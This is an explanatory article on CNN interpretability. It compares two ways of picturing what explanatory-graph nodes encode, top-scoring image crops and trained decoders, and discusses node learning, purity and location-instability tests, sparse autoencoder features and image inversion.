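# Two ways to see what a CNN graph node encodes: its most strongly activating image parts, or a trained decoder

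## What a node in an explanatory graph is

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a type of neural network used mostly on images. It passes an image through a stack of layers and outputs, for example, the name of the animal in it. The chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* still counts CNNs among the foundations of computer vision, alongside the newer vision transformers. It is hard to tell from the outside what a CNN's middle layers respond to, and the explanatory graph is one attempt to find out.

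Explanatory graphs come from a group around Quanshi Zhang, then at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) sorted the responses inside trained CNNs into nodes, each meant to stand for one part of an object, such as a horse's ear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) described the same method at greater length in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*. A node is a handful of numbers, so to see what it encodes, one has to make a picture of it. The group made these pictures in two ways, by cropping real images and by generating images with a second network.

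### Filters, feature maps and receptive fields

A CNN is built mainly from convolutional layers, which apply filters, small grids of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath them and adds up the products. A large sum means the input at that spot resembles the pattern in the weights. The sums form a grid called the filter's feature map, and each cell of that grid, with its response value, is a unit. Most CNNs then set negative responses to zero.

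A layer has many filters, often hundreds, and each produces one feature map. Each filter in the next layer slides over all of these maps at once, so it can respond to a particular arrangement of the patterns that earlier filters respond to. Over several layers, this lets a network go from detecting edges to detecting eyes.

Each unit depends on only a patch of the original image, its receptive field. In the first layer, this patch is a few pixels wide. Each further layer widens it, as do pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps by summarising small blocks of values. Near the top of the network, a unit's receptive field can in theory cover a large share of the image, but Zhang and Zhu (2018) point out in their survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, that the region that actually drives a unit is smaller than the filter sizes imply. A unit high in the network therefore still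 marks a fairly definite place in the image. The explanatory graph relies on this because it treats every unit as a point and projects that point onto the image.

### One filter, several parts

Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that filters in the higher layers of a CNN respond to more than one thing. Their usual example is a filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse, and the survey describes one that responds to head and tail. The same filter may also respond to a texture or to something in the background. Its feature map for a single picture then has several peaks, some from parts of the animal and some from noise, so a strong response reveals little about which part caused it. If each filter responded to only one part, such as an ear, its feature map would show where that part was in the picture, and a graph would be unnecessary.

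Zhang and colleagues sort the peaks using the fact that an animal's parts keep roughly the same arrangement. If a peak marks a horse's ear, other filters should respond to neighbouring parts, such as the face, and the offset between ear and face should stay about the same across photographs. A tuft of grass that activates the same filter has no such steady neighbours. The method can therefore separate the peaks by their position relative to other parts. Its main practical attraction is that nobody has to label an ear or a neck.

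The explanatory graph has one layer for each convolutional layer that the researchers choose to explain. Each filter in those convolutional layers gets a fixed number of nodes. An edge links a node to one in the next graph layer up and records that their two parts tend to appear together, and at what offset. A node has no fixed position in the feature map. A node for an ear should follow the ear, which may be at the top left in one picture and near the middle in another.

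### Learning the nodes

The algorithm learns the graph from the top layer down. High layers tend to respond to large, distinctive parts, while lower layers respond to small, simple shapes that are hard to tell apart by themselves. So the algorithm places the large parts first, then uses their positions to distinguish the small ones.

Once the layer above is finished, each of its nodes has a position in every training image. Zhang and colleagues then treat the feature map of each filter in the current layer as a scatter of points, which they call "activation entities". The number of entities at unit x is F(x) = β · max(fₓ, 0), where fₓ is the unit's normalised response and β is a constant, which they set to 1. A unit with a response of 5 therefore counts as five entities at its position, and a unit with a response of zero or below counts as none.

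Finding parts has now become a clustering problem: given points scattered over a plane, which group does each belong to? The answer takes the form of a mixture model, in which every point comes from one of several possible sources. The probability of a layer's feature maps for one image is

P(X | R, θ) = ∏ₓ { Σᵥ P(V) · P(pₓ | V, R, θ) }^F(x)

Here X is the set of feature maps, and pₓ is the position of unit x projected onto the image. The product runs over every unit x in the feature maps. R holds the positions of the upper layer's nodes in this image, and θ holds the quantities to learn. The sum runs over the unit's candidate sources V, which are all the nodes of its own filter plus one dummy source for noise. If the filter has n nodes, P(V) is 1/(n + 1) for every source. The last factor, P(pₓ | V, R, θ), measures how well the position pₓ suits source V. Because of the exponent F(x), a unit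 that counts as five entities enters the product five times. Learning means choosing θ to maximize the probability of X, multiplied over all training images.

Whatever distinguishes one node from another sits in that position term. Each node V has a prior position μ(V) and a set E(V) of M linked nodes in the layer above. For a real node the term is

P(pₓ | V, R, θ) = γ · ∏ Gauss(pₓ ; μ(V) − μ(V′) + p(V′), σ(V′)²)^(1/M)

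with the product running over the linked nodes V′. The difference μ(V) − μ(V′) is the usual offset between the two parts, and p(V′) is the place where V′ turned up in this particular image. Adding them gives the place where V ought to be, judging by V′ alone. The Gaussian, a bell curve with variance σ(V′)², is highest at that place and falls off with distance. The exponent 1/M averages over the linked nodes, and γ is a scaling constant that cancels out during learning.

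Zhang and colleagues note that the product in the formula is proportional to a single Gaussian. Its centre is μ(V) plus a weighted average of how far the linked nodes have moved from their prior positions. If the face and everything else linked to the ear sit 30 pixels further left than usual, the expected position of the ear also moves 30 pixels left.

The dummy source accounts for noise. Its position term is a constant, γτ, throughout the image, with τ set to 0.1. The algorithm divides the credit for a unit among the sources in proportion to their position terms. If the only sources are one node and the dummy, and γ is left out, a node with a term of 0.3 gets 0.3 out of 0.4, or three quarters of the credit. A node with a term of 0.01 gets about 9 percent, and the rest goes to the dummy. Responses that have no steady relation to any known part therefore have little influence on the nodes.

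Learning then alternates between two steps for T = 20 rounds, starting from random prior positions and no real links. First, the algorithm uses the current nodes to compute the shares of credit and moves each prior position μ(V) slightly towards the units that the node accounts for, giving stronger responses more weight. Second, it picks, for each node, the M upper-layer nodes that make the observed feature maps most probable, adding them greedily rather than trying every combination. This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting mixture models when it is unknown which point belongs to which cluster.

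The top layer has no layer above it, so there the model uses a plain Gaussian around μ(V), and the expected position is the same in every image. This cruder rule presumably works as well as it does because Zhang and colleagues crop every training image to the animal, which puts heads and tails in roughly similar places.

A node has no template of its own for what its part looks like. All the nodes of a filter share that filter's weights, and they differ in their expected positions and in which upper nodes they are linked to. "Ear node" is a convenient label for something closer to "this filter, responding at this place relative to those other parts".

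### The inference score

Once the graph exists, someone can give the CNN a new picture and work out where each node belongs. For node V and each unit x in its filter's feature map, the inference score is

S = F(x) · P(pₓ | V, R, θ)

that is, the strength of the response multiplied by how well its position fits the node. The node goes to the unit with the highest score, and that unit's position becomes the node's inferred position in this image. The layer below then uses it as part of its own R.

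Because the score is a product, a node may not match the unit with the strongest response in its filter's map. For example, in a picture of a horse, a filter might respond most strongly at the head, with a value of 8, and respond with 5 at the neck. Suppose the linked nodes of the neck node put its expected position exactly on the neck, two standard deviations from the head. A Gaussian falls to exp(−d²/2) of its peak height at a distance of d standard deviations. Leaving out the constant that both units share, the neck scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the head scores 8 × exp(−2), or about 1.1, so the node matches the neck. The head would need a response of about 37 to win at that distance. If it were only one standard deviation away, it would score about 4.9 and still lose.

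So a picture can strongly activate a filter without strongly activating one of its nodes. Ranking pictures by a node's inference score can put one in which the filter reaches 8 in the wrong place below one in which it never exceeds 5. This ranking may be nearly the same as a ranking by the filter's highest activation if the node's expected position coincides with the part that activates the filter most strongly.

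The rule has two side effects that matter for any picture of a node. It returns the best-scoring unit even when the part is missing from the image, so a missing part shows up only as a low score. It also handles each node separately, so it can return the same unit for two nodes of the same filter.

### How large the graphs are

Most of the group's illustrations come from VGG-16, a CNN with thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Zhang and colleagues started with a copy trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. They trained it further to distinguish one animal category from background images, then built a graph for the resulting network. Each graph therefore describes a network specialised in one category, such as horses or birds. They covered 37 animal categories across three datasets, and chose animals because their bodies bend, which makes their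 parts harder to locate than those of rigid objects.

The explanatory graph for VGG-16 covers the 9th, 10th, 12th and 13th convolutional layers, with M = 15 links per node. Each filter in the first two of these layers has 40 nodes, and each filter in the last two has 20. Each layer has 512 filters, so the graph has (40 + 40 + 20 + 20) × 512 = 61,440 nodes.

For two residual networks (a later CNN design with shortcuts between layers), they used three layers with 128, 256 and 512 filters and gave each filter 40, 20 and 10 nodes respectively. That makes 5,120 nodes per layer and 15,360 per network. The feature maps in the last layer measure 7 by 7, so each filter's ten nodes share 49 units. They also built graphs for the encoder of a VAE-GAN, an image-generating network, with 52, 26 and 13 nodes per filter.

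Zhang and colleagues set these node counts in advance, so a filter in the 13th layer of VGG-16 gets twenty nodes whether it responds to two parts of a horse or to a dozen. One of their questions was how many patterns can activate a filter, but the method as they ran it takes that number as an input. If a filter has more nodes than parts it responds to, several nodes will probably settle on the same part, or on slightly different spots within it.

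Some of the evidence that nodes follow parts comes from locating parts in new images, without any pictures of nodes. Zhang and colleagues took three labelled examples of an animal's head, retrieved the nodes that tended to sit near it, and used those nodes to find the head in new images. Over the animal categories of one dataset, the average normalised distance between the predicted and true positions was 0.125, compared with 0.134 for a method that had used part labels to select its patterns. That is a good result for nodes learned without labels. But the procedure used a tenth of all the nodes in the graph, so it supports the claim that the nodes jointly carry information about where parts are. It is much weaker evidence that any particular node stands for one part and nothing else. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that textures remain hard to separate out, and they call the graph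 a rough representation of what the CNN has learned.

### Polysemantic filters and sparse autoencoder features

Much of the later research on visualizing the inside of a network studies objects other than graph nodes, but one of its terms, "polysemantic", will come up often. A filter or neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter in a residual network that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. A common explanation is that networks learn more concepts than they have neurons, so some neurons have to represent more than one. The horse filter is a milder case, because the head and neck it responds to belong to the same animal.

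Researchers are still looking for ways to separate such mixtures. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a filter or neuron into several pieces according to which elements of the layer below drive it, with the pieces built to sum exactly to the original response. Its aim is close to that of the explanatory graph, but Zhang and colleagues separate a filter's responses by where they occur rather than by what caused them.

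The more popular approach is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. In a CNN, its input is typically the list a of responses that all the filters in a layer give at one image position. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) sets out the standard form. An encoder maps a to a longer list h = ReLU(Wa + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then reconstructs a as â = W′h + b′. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁, in which the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of h to zero. Each entry of h has a corresponding direction in the space of the layer's activations, and researchers in this field call that direction a feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) explains this usage for vision models.

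At best, a feature is more selective than any single neuron. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to an older CNN that contains a neuron responding to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoders split this neuron mainly into two features, each responding to one orientation, plus a leftover feature that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty λ, the leftover feature weakened and the other two grew stronger.

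A graph node belongs to exactly one filter and is defined mostly by position, whereas a sparse autoencoder feature usually combines many filters and has no expected position. Findings about features, or about whole filters, therefore apply to nodes only by analogy. The word "decoder" also has two meanings here, because the decoder inside a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations, while the one Zhang and colleagues used for their nodes produces images.

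One way to picture a node is to collect the image parts that activate it most strongly, meaning those with the highest inference scores. The other is to feed the activations that the graph assigned to its nodes into a decoder, a network trained to turn activations back into a picture.

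## The case for showing the image parts that activate a node most

The most direct way to find out what a node encodes is to look at the parts of real photographs where its inference score is highest. Zhang and colleagues did this for nodes from their explanatory graphs and printed the results as small square crops, grouped by node. If every crop in a group shows a horse's ear, the node probably encodes the ear, or at least something horses' ears have in common.

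### Making the crops

The procedure needs a finished graph and a set of photographs, each cropped to the animal. In each photograph, the graph matches the node to its best-scoring unit. Zhang and colleagues project that unit's position onto the photograph and cut out a 70 × 70 pixel square there. They then rank the squares from all the photographs by inference score and show the highest-scoring ones.

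The ranking matters because a node returns a unit even when the image lacks the part it encodes. The crop from that image will show something irrelevant, but its low score should put it far down the list. The drawback is that the viewer sees only the node's highest-scoring crops.

One pass of the CNN over the photographs scores all the nodes, since the scores come from the same feature maps. Most of the work is in looking at the results. Nine crops for each of the 61,440 nodes in a VGG-16 graph would make more than half a million crops, so a printed figure can show only a tiny selection.

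The crops are 70 pixels wide for every layer, although receptive fields grow from layer to layer. In VGG-16, the theoretical receptive field, calculated from the filter and pooling sizes, is 76 pixels wide for a unit in the 9th convolutional layer and 196 pixels wide for a unit in the 13th. A 70-pixel crop therefore shows most of the area that could affect a 9th-layer unit, but only about an eighth of the area that could affect a 13th-layer unit. The region that actually drives a unit is smaller than its theoretical receptive field, so 70 pixels may be about right for the upper layers too, but the size was chosen by convention rather than by measuring that region.

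The positions are fairly coarse as well. The last layer of the residual networks has a 7 by 7 feature map, so at the usual input width of 224 pixels, neighbouring units are 32 pixels apart, nearly half the width of a crop.

Most of these crops come from networks that recognise a single kind of animal. The group also trained a VGG-16 to separate six kinds (birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep) from fourteen other categories. In that network, a node's top crops usually showed a part that several of the animals share. These crops are harder to describe, but they can rule out some interpretations. For example, a node whose crops include both cats and cows is not a detector for cats' ears.

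### Heat maps

Zhang and colleagues also drew heat maps, which show many nodes in one photograph, whereas a group of crops shows one node across many. For each map, they took one layer of the graph, kept the half of its nodes with the highest inference scores in that photograph, and drew each as a Gaussian blob at its inferred position. The node's score sets the blob's weight and the node's variance sets its width, so a high-scoring node looks brighter and a node with a loosely defined position looks more spread out. For the top layer of a VGG-16 graph, the map is the sum of 5,120 blobs.

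They compared these maps with those from Grad-CAM, a common method for marking the image regions that contribute most to a CNN's output for a class. Grad-CAM's maps concentrated on the most distinctive parts of the animal, while the node heat maps covered the whole animal fairly evenly and mostly left out the background. The group later acknowledged that Grad-CAM's maps fit human intuition better, but argued that their own better show which parts the network encodes.

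A heat map is a reasonable check that the nodes are on the animal, but it can't show what any single node responds to, because thousands of blobs overlap. Some of the even coverage is also unsurprising, because the nodes learned their positions from photographs cropped to the animal.

### Choosing the unit by its effect on the class output

By 2021 the group had added a second way of locating a part, which replaces the inference score with

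x̂ = argmaxₓ |fₓ · ∂y/∂fₓ|

Here y is the network's output for the target class, such as "horse", and fₓ is the response of unit x. The search covers all units in the filter's feature map. The gradient ∂y/∂fₓ is the rate at which y changes with fₓ. Multiplying it by fₓ gives a rough estimate of how much y would change if the response dropped to zero.

Suppose one unit has a response of 8 and a gradient of 0.1, and another has a response of 5 and a gradient of 0.3. The products are 0.8 and 1.5, so the rule picks the second unit despite its weaker response. The rule uses the absolute value, so it can also pick a unit that counts strongly against "horse".

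This rule measures something different from the inference score. A unit can fit the ear node perfectly and still have almost no effect on whether the network classifies the image as a horse. The formula also has no term for the node, so, taken literally, it picks the same unit for all twenty nodes of a filter in the top layer of VGG-16, which defeats the purpose of splitting the filter. The product makes more sense as a point of comparison, and the group also used it that way, as an alternative to the inference score for choosing which of a node's results to show human raters.

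### From cat neurons to image patches

Studying a unit through the inputs that activate it is a much older method than CNNs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call the images that strongly activate a cell its preferred stimuli. They later used the same technique to find cells that respond to faces or to particular celebrities.

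The experiment is much easier with an artificial network, because researchers can run it on a huge collection of images and record every unit. In 2014, Ross Girshick and colleagues ranked image regions by how strongly they activated a single unit in a CNN and displayed the top ones. That same year, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published figures showing a feature map's nine strongest activations next to the image patches that caused them. Showing the top nine has since become a common practice, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

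Anyone who makes such pictures has to decide how much of the image to show. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues decided this by measuring which region the unit depended on. They covered small patches of an image one at a time and recorded how much the unit's response changed. Zhang and colleagues call an accurate estimate of this region crucial for understanding a filter, so it is a little odd that their own crops are all the same size.

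The same decision comes up with vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers sparse autoencoder features, not graph nodes, in every layer of three of these networks. Researchers usually present such a feature by showing the whole image that activates it most. This works badly in the early layers, where a feature often activates in just a few patches and sometimes in only one. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so when a feature activates in only one, the viewer has to guess which half a percent of the image matters.

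The study therefore also shows the most strongly activating patches. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners. It activates only when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid, not when the grid splits the corner across several patches. This would be very hard to spot from whole photographs. More generally, the early features had looked uninterpretable, and seeing the patches removed most of the difficulty.

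### Why use real image parts?

A crop is a piece of a photograph, so everything it shows was in the image that gave the node its high score. This isn't true of generated images. Nguyen and colleagues describe methods that start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to increase a unit's response. Without further constraints, the result is often a fine-grained pattern that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Researchers can add constraints that favour natural-looking images, but then the picture partly reflects those constraints.

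Crops also need no second network. Producing them only requires calculating the node's position, projecting it onto the photograph and ranking the results, so anyone with the CNN, the graph and the photographs can repeat the process. Zhang and colleagues wrote that networks which turn feature maps back into images "cannot mathematically ensure the visualization result reflects actual neural representations", although they went on to use one.

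The strongest argument seems to be that a set of crops can provide evidence against an interpretation of a node. If a supposed ear node responds about as strongly to hooves, the crops will include hooves as well as ears. A single generated image doesn't provide this check.

There is some evidence that showing the most activating image parts works in practice, though it comes from sparse autoencoder features and neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* sampled 640 displays of activating images and patches per layer from a mixture of features and raw neurons. The researchers rated each display as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing whether it showed a feature or a neuron. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups rated the features higher than the neurons in every layer. If such displays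 made any unit look meaningful, the neurons should have been rated just as highly.

Features in the middle layers also received lower ratings than those in early or late layers, which the researchers attributed to abstract patterns that take effort to recognise, such as the gap between two objects. They sorted features into types, including one for features whose patches fell into several unrelated groups and another for features with no visible pattern. They also found that some features were hard to describe concisely in words even though the activating images or patches showed a clear pattern, so the pictures are worth keeping even when a feature has a label.

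Nguyen and colleagues raise several objections to relying on existing images. One is that the space of possible images is so vast that a collection may lack those that would reveal most about a unit. This could easily happen with a graph node. If every photograph of a horse's ear also shows the top of its head, ranking the photographs can't show which of the two activates the node.

They also point out that it is often unclear which part of an image causes the response. For example, a unit that activates for a bird on a branch might be responding to the branch. The graph reduces this ambiguity because it supplies a position, and cropping the image there removes most of the scene. Some ambiguity remains, since a crop of an ear also includes its outline, its colour and a bit of background.

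Their third objection is that the top nine images may reflect only one of several things that a unit responds to. This is a serious problem for whole filters. The nine strongest activations of the horse filter might all be heads, and the viewer would never learn that the filter also responds to the neck. An explanatory graph gives the neck its own node, with a separate ranking and crops, so much of the objection no longer applies, at least if each node really stands for one part. A node's weaker activations could still differ from its strongest ones.

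### Human-rated purity

Zhang and colleagues tested whether nodes stick to one part by asking people to look at the crops. For each node, raters counted how many of the top K results showed the same part, and the share that did is the node's purity. The number K varies from node to node. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest over N images, it satisfies, as nearly as possible,

S₁ + … + S_K = 0.3 · (S₁ + … + S_N)

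K is the number of top images whose scores add up to about 30 percent of the node's total. For example, if a node scores 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 on ten images, the total is 40, and 30 percent of that is 12. The first two images add up to 12, so K is 2. If both show a beak, the purity is 100 percent.

A node that scores 4 on all ten images would have a K of 3. This is the largest K possible with ten images, because the top K images always hold at least their proportional share of the total score. The raters therefore judge at most about 30 percent of the images for any node, and often fewer. A node that gets most of its score from a single image has a K of 1 and can't fail.

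Zhang and colleagues tested the nodes in the second layer of each graph, using networks trained on bird photographs. They compared these nodes with two ways of using the raw filters. One used all the activations in a filter's feature map to describe a part, and the other used only the highest peak. Both kept the images that accounted for 30 percent of the filter's total activation.

A layer has many more nodes than filters, and many of the nodes may be weak. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also averaged over only the nodes with the highest total scores, using as many nodes as there were filters. In the second layer of the VGG-16 graph, that means 512 of 20,480 nodes.

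Zhang and colleagues report that the nodes represented parts much more meaningfully than the raw filters did, and that the filters' image regions mixed several parts. The comparison with the highest peak is the more informative one, because both methods pick a single unit from the same filter's responses and the researchers drew the image regions in the same way. The difference should therefore come mostly from the graph, which takes position into account and gives each filter several nodes.

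The result's reliability depends on the raters, but the papers describe them only briefly, without giving their number or how often they agreed. It is also unclear what should count as the same part. A rater who accepts an eye and a beak as "head" will find higher purity than one who separates them.

### Location instability

The second test replaces the raters with a measurement. If a node always marks the same part of a bird, its distance from fixed landmarks on the bird should stay about the same from one photograph to the next. Zhang and colleagues used three landmarks whose true positions they knew: the head, the back and the tail. In each photograph they measured the distance from the node's inferred position to each landmark and divided it by the diagonal of the image. The location instability of the node is

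(√var(d_head) + √var(d_back) + √var(d_tail)) / 3

where var is the variance over the photographs. Each square root is a standard deviation, so the formula gives the typical variation in distance, averaged over the three landmarks. Lower is better.

If a node's distances from the head in four photographs are 0.10, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.12, their standard deviation is 0.01. A filter whose highest peak jumps between the head and the tail might give distances of 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

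Zhang and colleagues computed the instability of 500 nodes per network, using the 20 photographs on which each node scored highest. For comparison, they took the 500 filters with the strongest activations and used the position of each filter's highest response.

| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
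| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VAE-GAN | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the VGG-16 figures correspond to a variation of about 20 pixels for the nodes and 44 for the filters. Two earlier methods did no better, or only slightly better, than the filters of VGG-16 and the residual networks. The method that mined recurring patches directly from images scored 0.1341, and the one that selected part detectors from a CNN scored 0.2291.

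These differences are large and go in the same direction in four quite different networks. A score of zero is not realistic, because even a node that perfectly follows a bird's wing tip will move relative to the head whenever the wing opens.

However, there are two reasons to be a bit cautious about the size of the gap. The first is that the nodes in the test may be a much more select group than the filters. The 500 top-scoring nodes make up less than 1 percent of a VGG-16 graph, while 500 filters would be about a quarter of the 2,048 filters in the layers the graph covers.

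The second reason is that the graph uses position to choose the unit, so nodes should have steadier positions than raw peaks even if what they mark isn't a meaningful part. A useful comparison would have been a method that ignores the feature map and always points to the same spot in the cropped photograph. If that method also had low instability, much of the improvement would come from the birds being in similar places. Without this comparison, the results show that nodes are more stable than raw filters, but not how much of that stability comes from the network's responses.

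### What the viewer adds

The earlier few-shot test, which involved finding heads from three labelled examples, gives further support. Zhang and colleagues report an average normalised distance of 0.0862 on bird photographs, compared with 0.0915 for the method that had used part labels.

This result and the instability scores don't depend on pictures of the nodes. They support the crops indirectly, by giving reason to think that the nodes and their positions are worth looking at. Purity does depend on people looking at the crops, but the raters only had to decide whether the crops matched each other. They didn't have to work out which shared feature activated the node or predict which new photographs would activate it.

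Suppose that all of a node's top crops show a bird's eye. The raters would give it high purity, its position would be stable, and a program could use it to find heads. A viewer would probably conclude that the node detects eyes. But it might respond to any small dark disc at the same distance from the beak, and a black spot in the plumage would then activate it just as well. To find out whether viewers make this mistake, researchers have to show them new images and check their predictions of the node's response, as later experiments did with other kinds of unit.

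## The case for training a decoder

Zhang and colleagues also visualized nodes with a decoder, which turns the activations of many nodes into a single image. If the activations come from a photograph of a bird and the decoded image still looks like a bird, the nodes presumably hold much of the information needed to draw one.

The decoder is older than the explanatory graph. Dosovitskiy and Brox introduced it in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) to find out which properties of an image a network's layers preserve or discard. They decoded complete layers, so their results apply to nodes only by analogy, but those results make it much clearer what a decoded picture is.

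### The expected pre-image

Let φ, the code of a photograph x, be the activations that x produces in one layer of a CNN. A CNN trained to name objects discards many differences between images, so many photographs can produce nearly the same code. These photographs are the code's pre-images, and we can't tell from the code alone which of them the CNN received.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to produce an image from the code. They left the CNN's weights fixed and adjusted only the decoder's, so as to minimise

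Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(φᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is a training image, φᵢ is its code and f(φᵢ) is the decoder's output. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared pixel differences between the two images.

Ideally, they would have calculated how probable every possible image is, given the code. That isn't feasible, so they settled for a single image per code, and the squared error determines which one. For a given code, let m be the average of all its pre-images, weighted by how common each one is. Then any output f satisfies

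E‖x − f‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − f‖²

where E stands for the average over the pre-images x. The first term on the right measures how much the pre-images differ from each other, and no decoder can change it. The second term is zero only if f equals m. The best possible output is therefore the average itself, E[x | φ], which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image.

Suppose a pixel is white in 75 percent of the images that share a code and black in the rest. If white is 1 and black is 0, the average is 0.75, so an ideal decoder outputs a light grey that matches none of the images. Its expected squared error is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75², or about 0.19. A decoder that always output white would be right for 75 percent of the images, but its expected squared error would be higher, at 0.25.

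Across a whole picture, this averaging looks like blur. If the code fixes the position of a horse's ear, the ear's edge is in the same place in all the pre-images and stays sharp in their average, but if the code leaves the position open by ten pixels, the edge is smeared over about ten pixels. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a sign of how much variation a layer ignores.

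This property is very useful, but it has limits. The decoder outputs the average of the pre-images and not their spread, so a pixel of 0.75 grey looks the same whether the pre-images disagree about it or are all light grey there. Blur can also come from a decoder that is too small or undertrained. And an average of pre-images may not itself be a pre-image, so feeding the blurred picture back into the CNN could produce quite a different code.

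### Up-convolution

A CNN shrinks its feature maps from layer to layer, so a decoder has to enlarge them again. Dosovitskiy and Brox used up-convolutional layers for this. Each layer doubles the width and height of its input by replacing every value with a 2 × 2 block, with the original value in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It then slides learned 5 × 5 filters over the enlarged grid, which fills in the zeros with combinations of nearby values.

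They applied the method to AlexNet, an influential CNN from 2012 with five convolutional layers (CONV1 to CONV5) and three fully connected layers (FC6 to FC8). After pooling, the output of CONV5 is a 6 by 6 grid with 256 values at each position. The decoder for this output has three ordinary convolutional layers followed by five up-convolutional layers, each of which doubles the grid's width and height, ending at 192 by 192 pixels. The resulting image has 110,592 colour values, twelve times as many as the CONV5 output. The decoder has to supply the rest from what it learned in training about how images usually look.

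The fully connected layers have no grid, so their decoders start with three fully connected layers, arrange the result as a 4 by 4 grid, and enlarge it to 128 by 128 pixels.

Each layer of AlexNet needed a separate decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained them on the ImageNet training set, with about 15 passes through it for the shallower networks and up to 60 for the deeper ones. The training needs no labels, because the decoder learns to reproduce the photograph that each code came from.

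### What came back from AlexNet's layers

Images decoded from the convolutional layers look very similar to the original photographs, although they lose more fine detail with each layer. The quality drops sharply at FC6. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the error by dividing the distance between the original and decoded images by the average distance between two test images. A perfect copy scores 0, and a different photograph chosen at random would score about 1. This error is roughly twice as large for FC6 as for CONV5.

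Pictures decoded from FC8, AlexNet's last layer, are blurry but still have the right colours, with large objects in roughly the right places. This is the most surprising of the results because FC8 has only 1,000 values, one for each class, and the network converts them directly into class probabilities. Classifying an object does not require a record of its colour or its place in the picture.

A decoder can fill in colours by learning which ones objects usually have. When Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded older image features that contain no colour, the decoder often supplied plausible colours for grass and sky. But they also changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green version and a blue one. The decoder recovered the colour from FC8, so the activations must contain colour information.

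They then decoded the apple's code in two other ways, once with only its five largest values and once with those five set to zero. The picture's quality depended much less on the five largest values than on the many small ones. Most of the information about the picture is evidently in the small values, even though the largest ones determine how AlexNet classifies it.

A poor reconstruction might reflect a weak decoder rather than missing information. To separate the two, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders with the same code size and decoder design, but let AlexNet's weights change along with the decoder's. The autoencoders reconstructed images almost perfectly from CONV5, and did much better than the fixed AlexNet from the fully connected layers. The gap between the two gives an estimate of how much information AlexNet discards because it was trained to classify images rather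 than reconstruct them.

### Inversion by optimisation

It is also possible to turn a code into a picture without training a second network. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, adjusted the pixels of a random image until it produced nearly the same activations as the original photograph. In simplified form, they minimised

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

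Here Φ(x) is the code of the current image and Φ₀ is the code to match. The first term compares activations rather than pixels, and the objective depends on the original photograph only through Φ₀. The second term, R(x), penalizes images that do not look natural, and λ sets its weight.

Mahendran and Vedaldi designed this penalty by hand. One part keeps the pixel values within a normal range. The other, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches. Its standard form left isolated spikes in the pictures, and a version that penalises large jumps more heavily removed the spikes but blurred the edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi set λ to 0.5 for the earliest layers and 50 for the last ones, partly by looking at which pictures came out best.

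The penalty is as essential here as it is for images generated to activate a single unit. With a much weaker penalty, the images matched the code very accurately but barely resembled natural images. A decoder needs no such penalty because it learns from photographs what images look like. However, this also makes it harder to know what the decoder has learned.

The two methods also treat uncertainty differently. Optimisation does not average over pre-images, so it need not output grey for the pixel that is white in 75 percent of them. One run may give white and another black, since both values occur in images with the right code. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this by inverting the same code several times and comparing the results. When they inverted codes from the last layers of an AlexNet copy, the reconstructions of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos, or parts of flamingos, in different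 positions and sizes.

Mahendran and Vedaldi later compared their method with trained inverses in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016). They noted that a trained inverse may produce an "average pre-image", which may reveal less about a code's ambiguities than a sample of different pre-images would. This seems right, because a few sharp images of flamingos in different places are easier to interpret than one blurred average of them.

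However, the sharp pictures can mislead too. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder recovered the original colours and positions from AlexNet's higher layers, but the sharp pictures from those layers lose both, so a viewer could easily conclude that the network discards them. An image can apparently match a code closely by the optimisation's measure and still lack information that a decoder can extract from that code.

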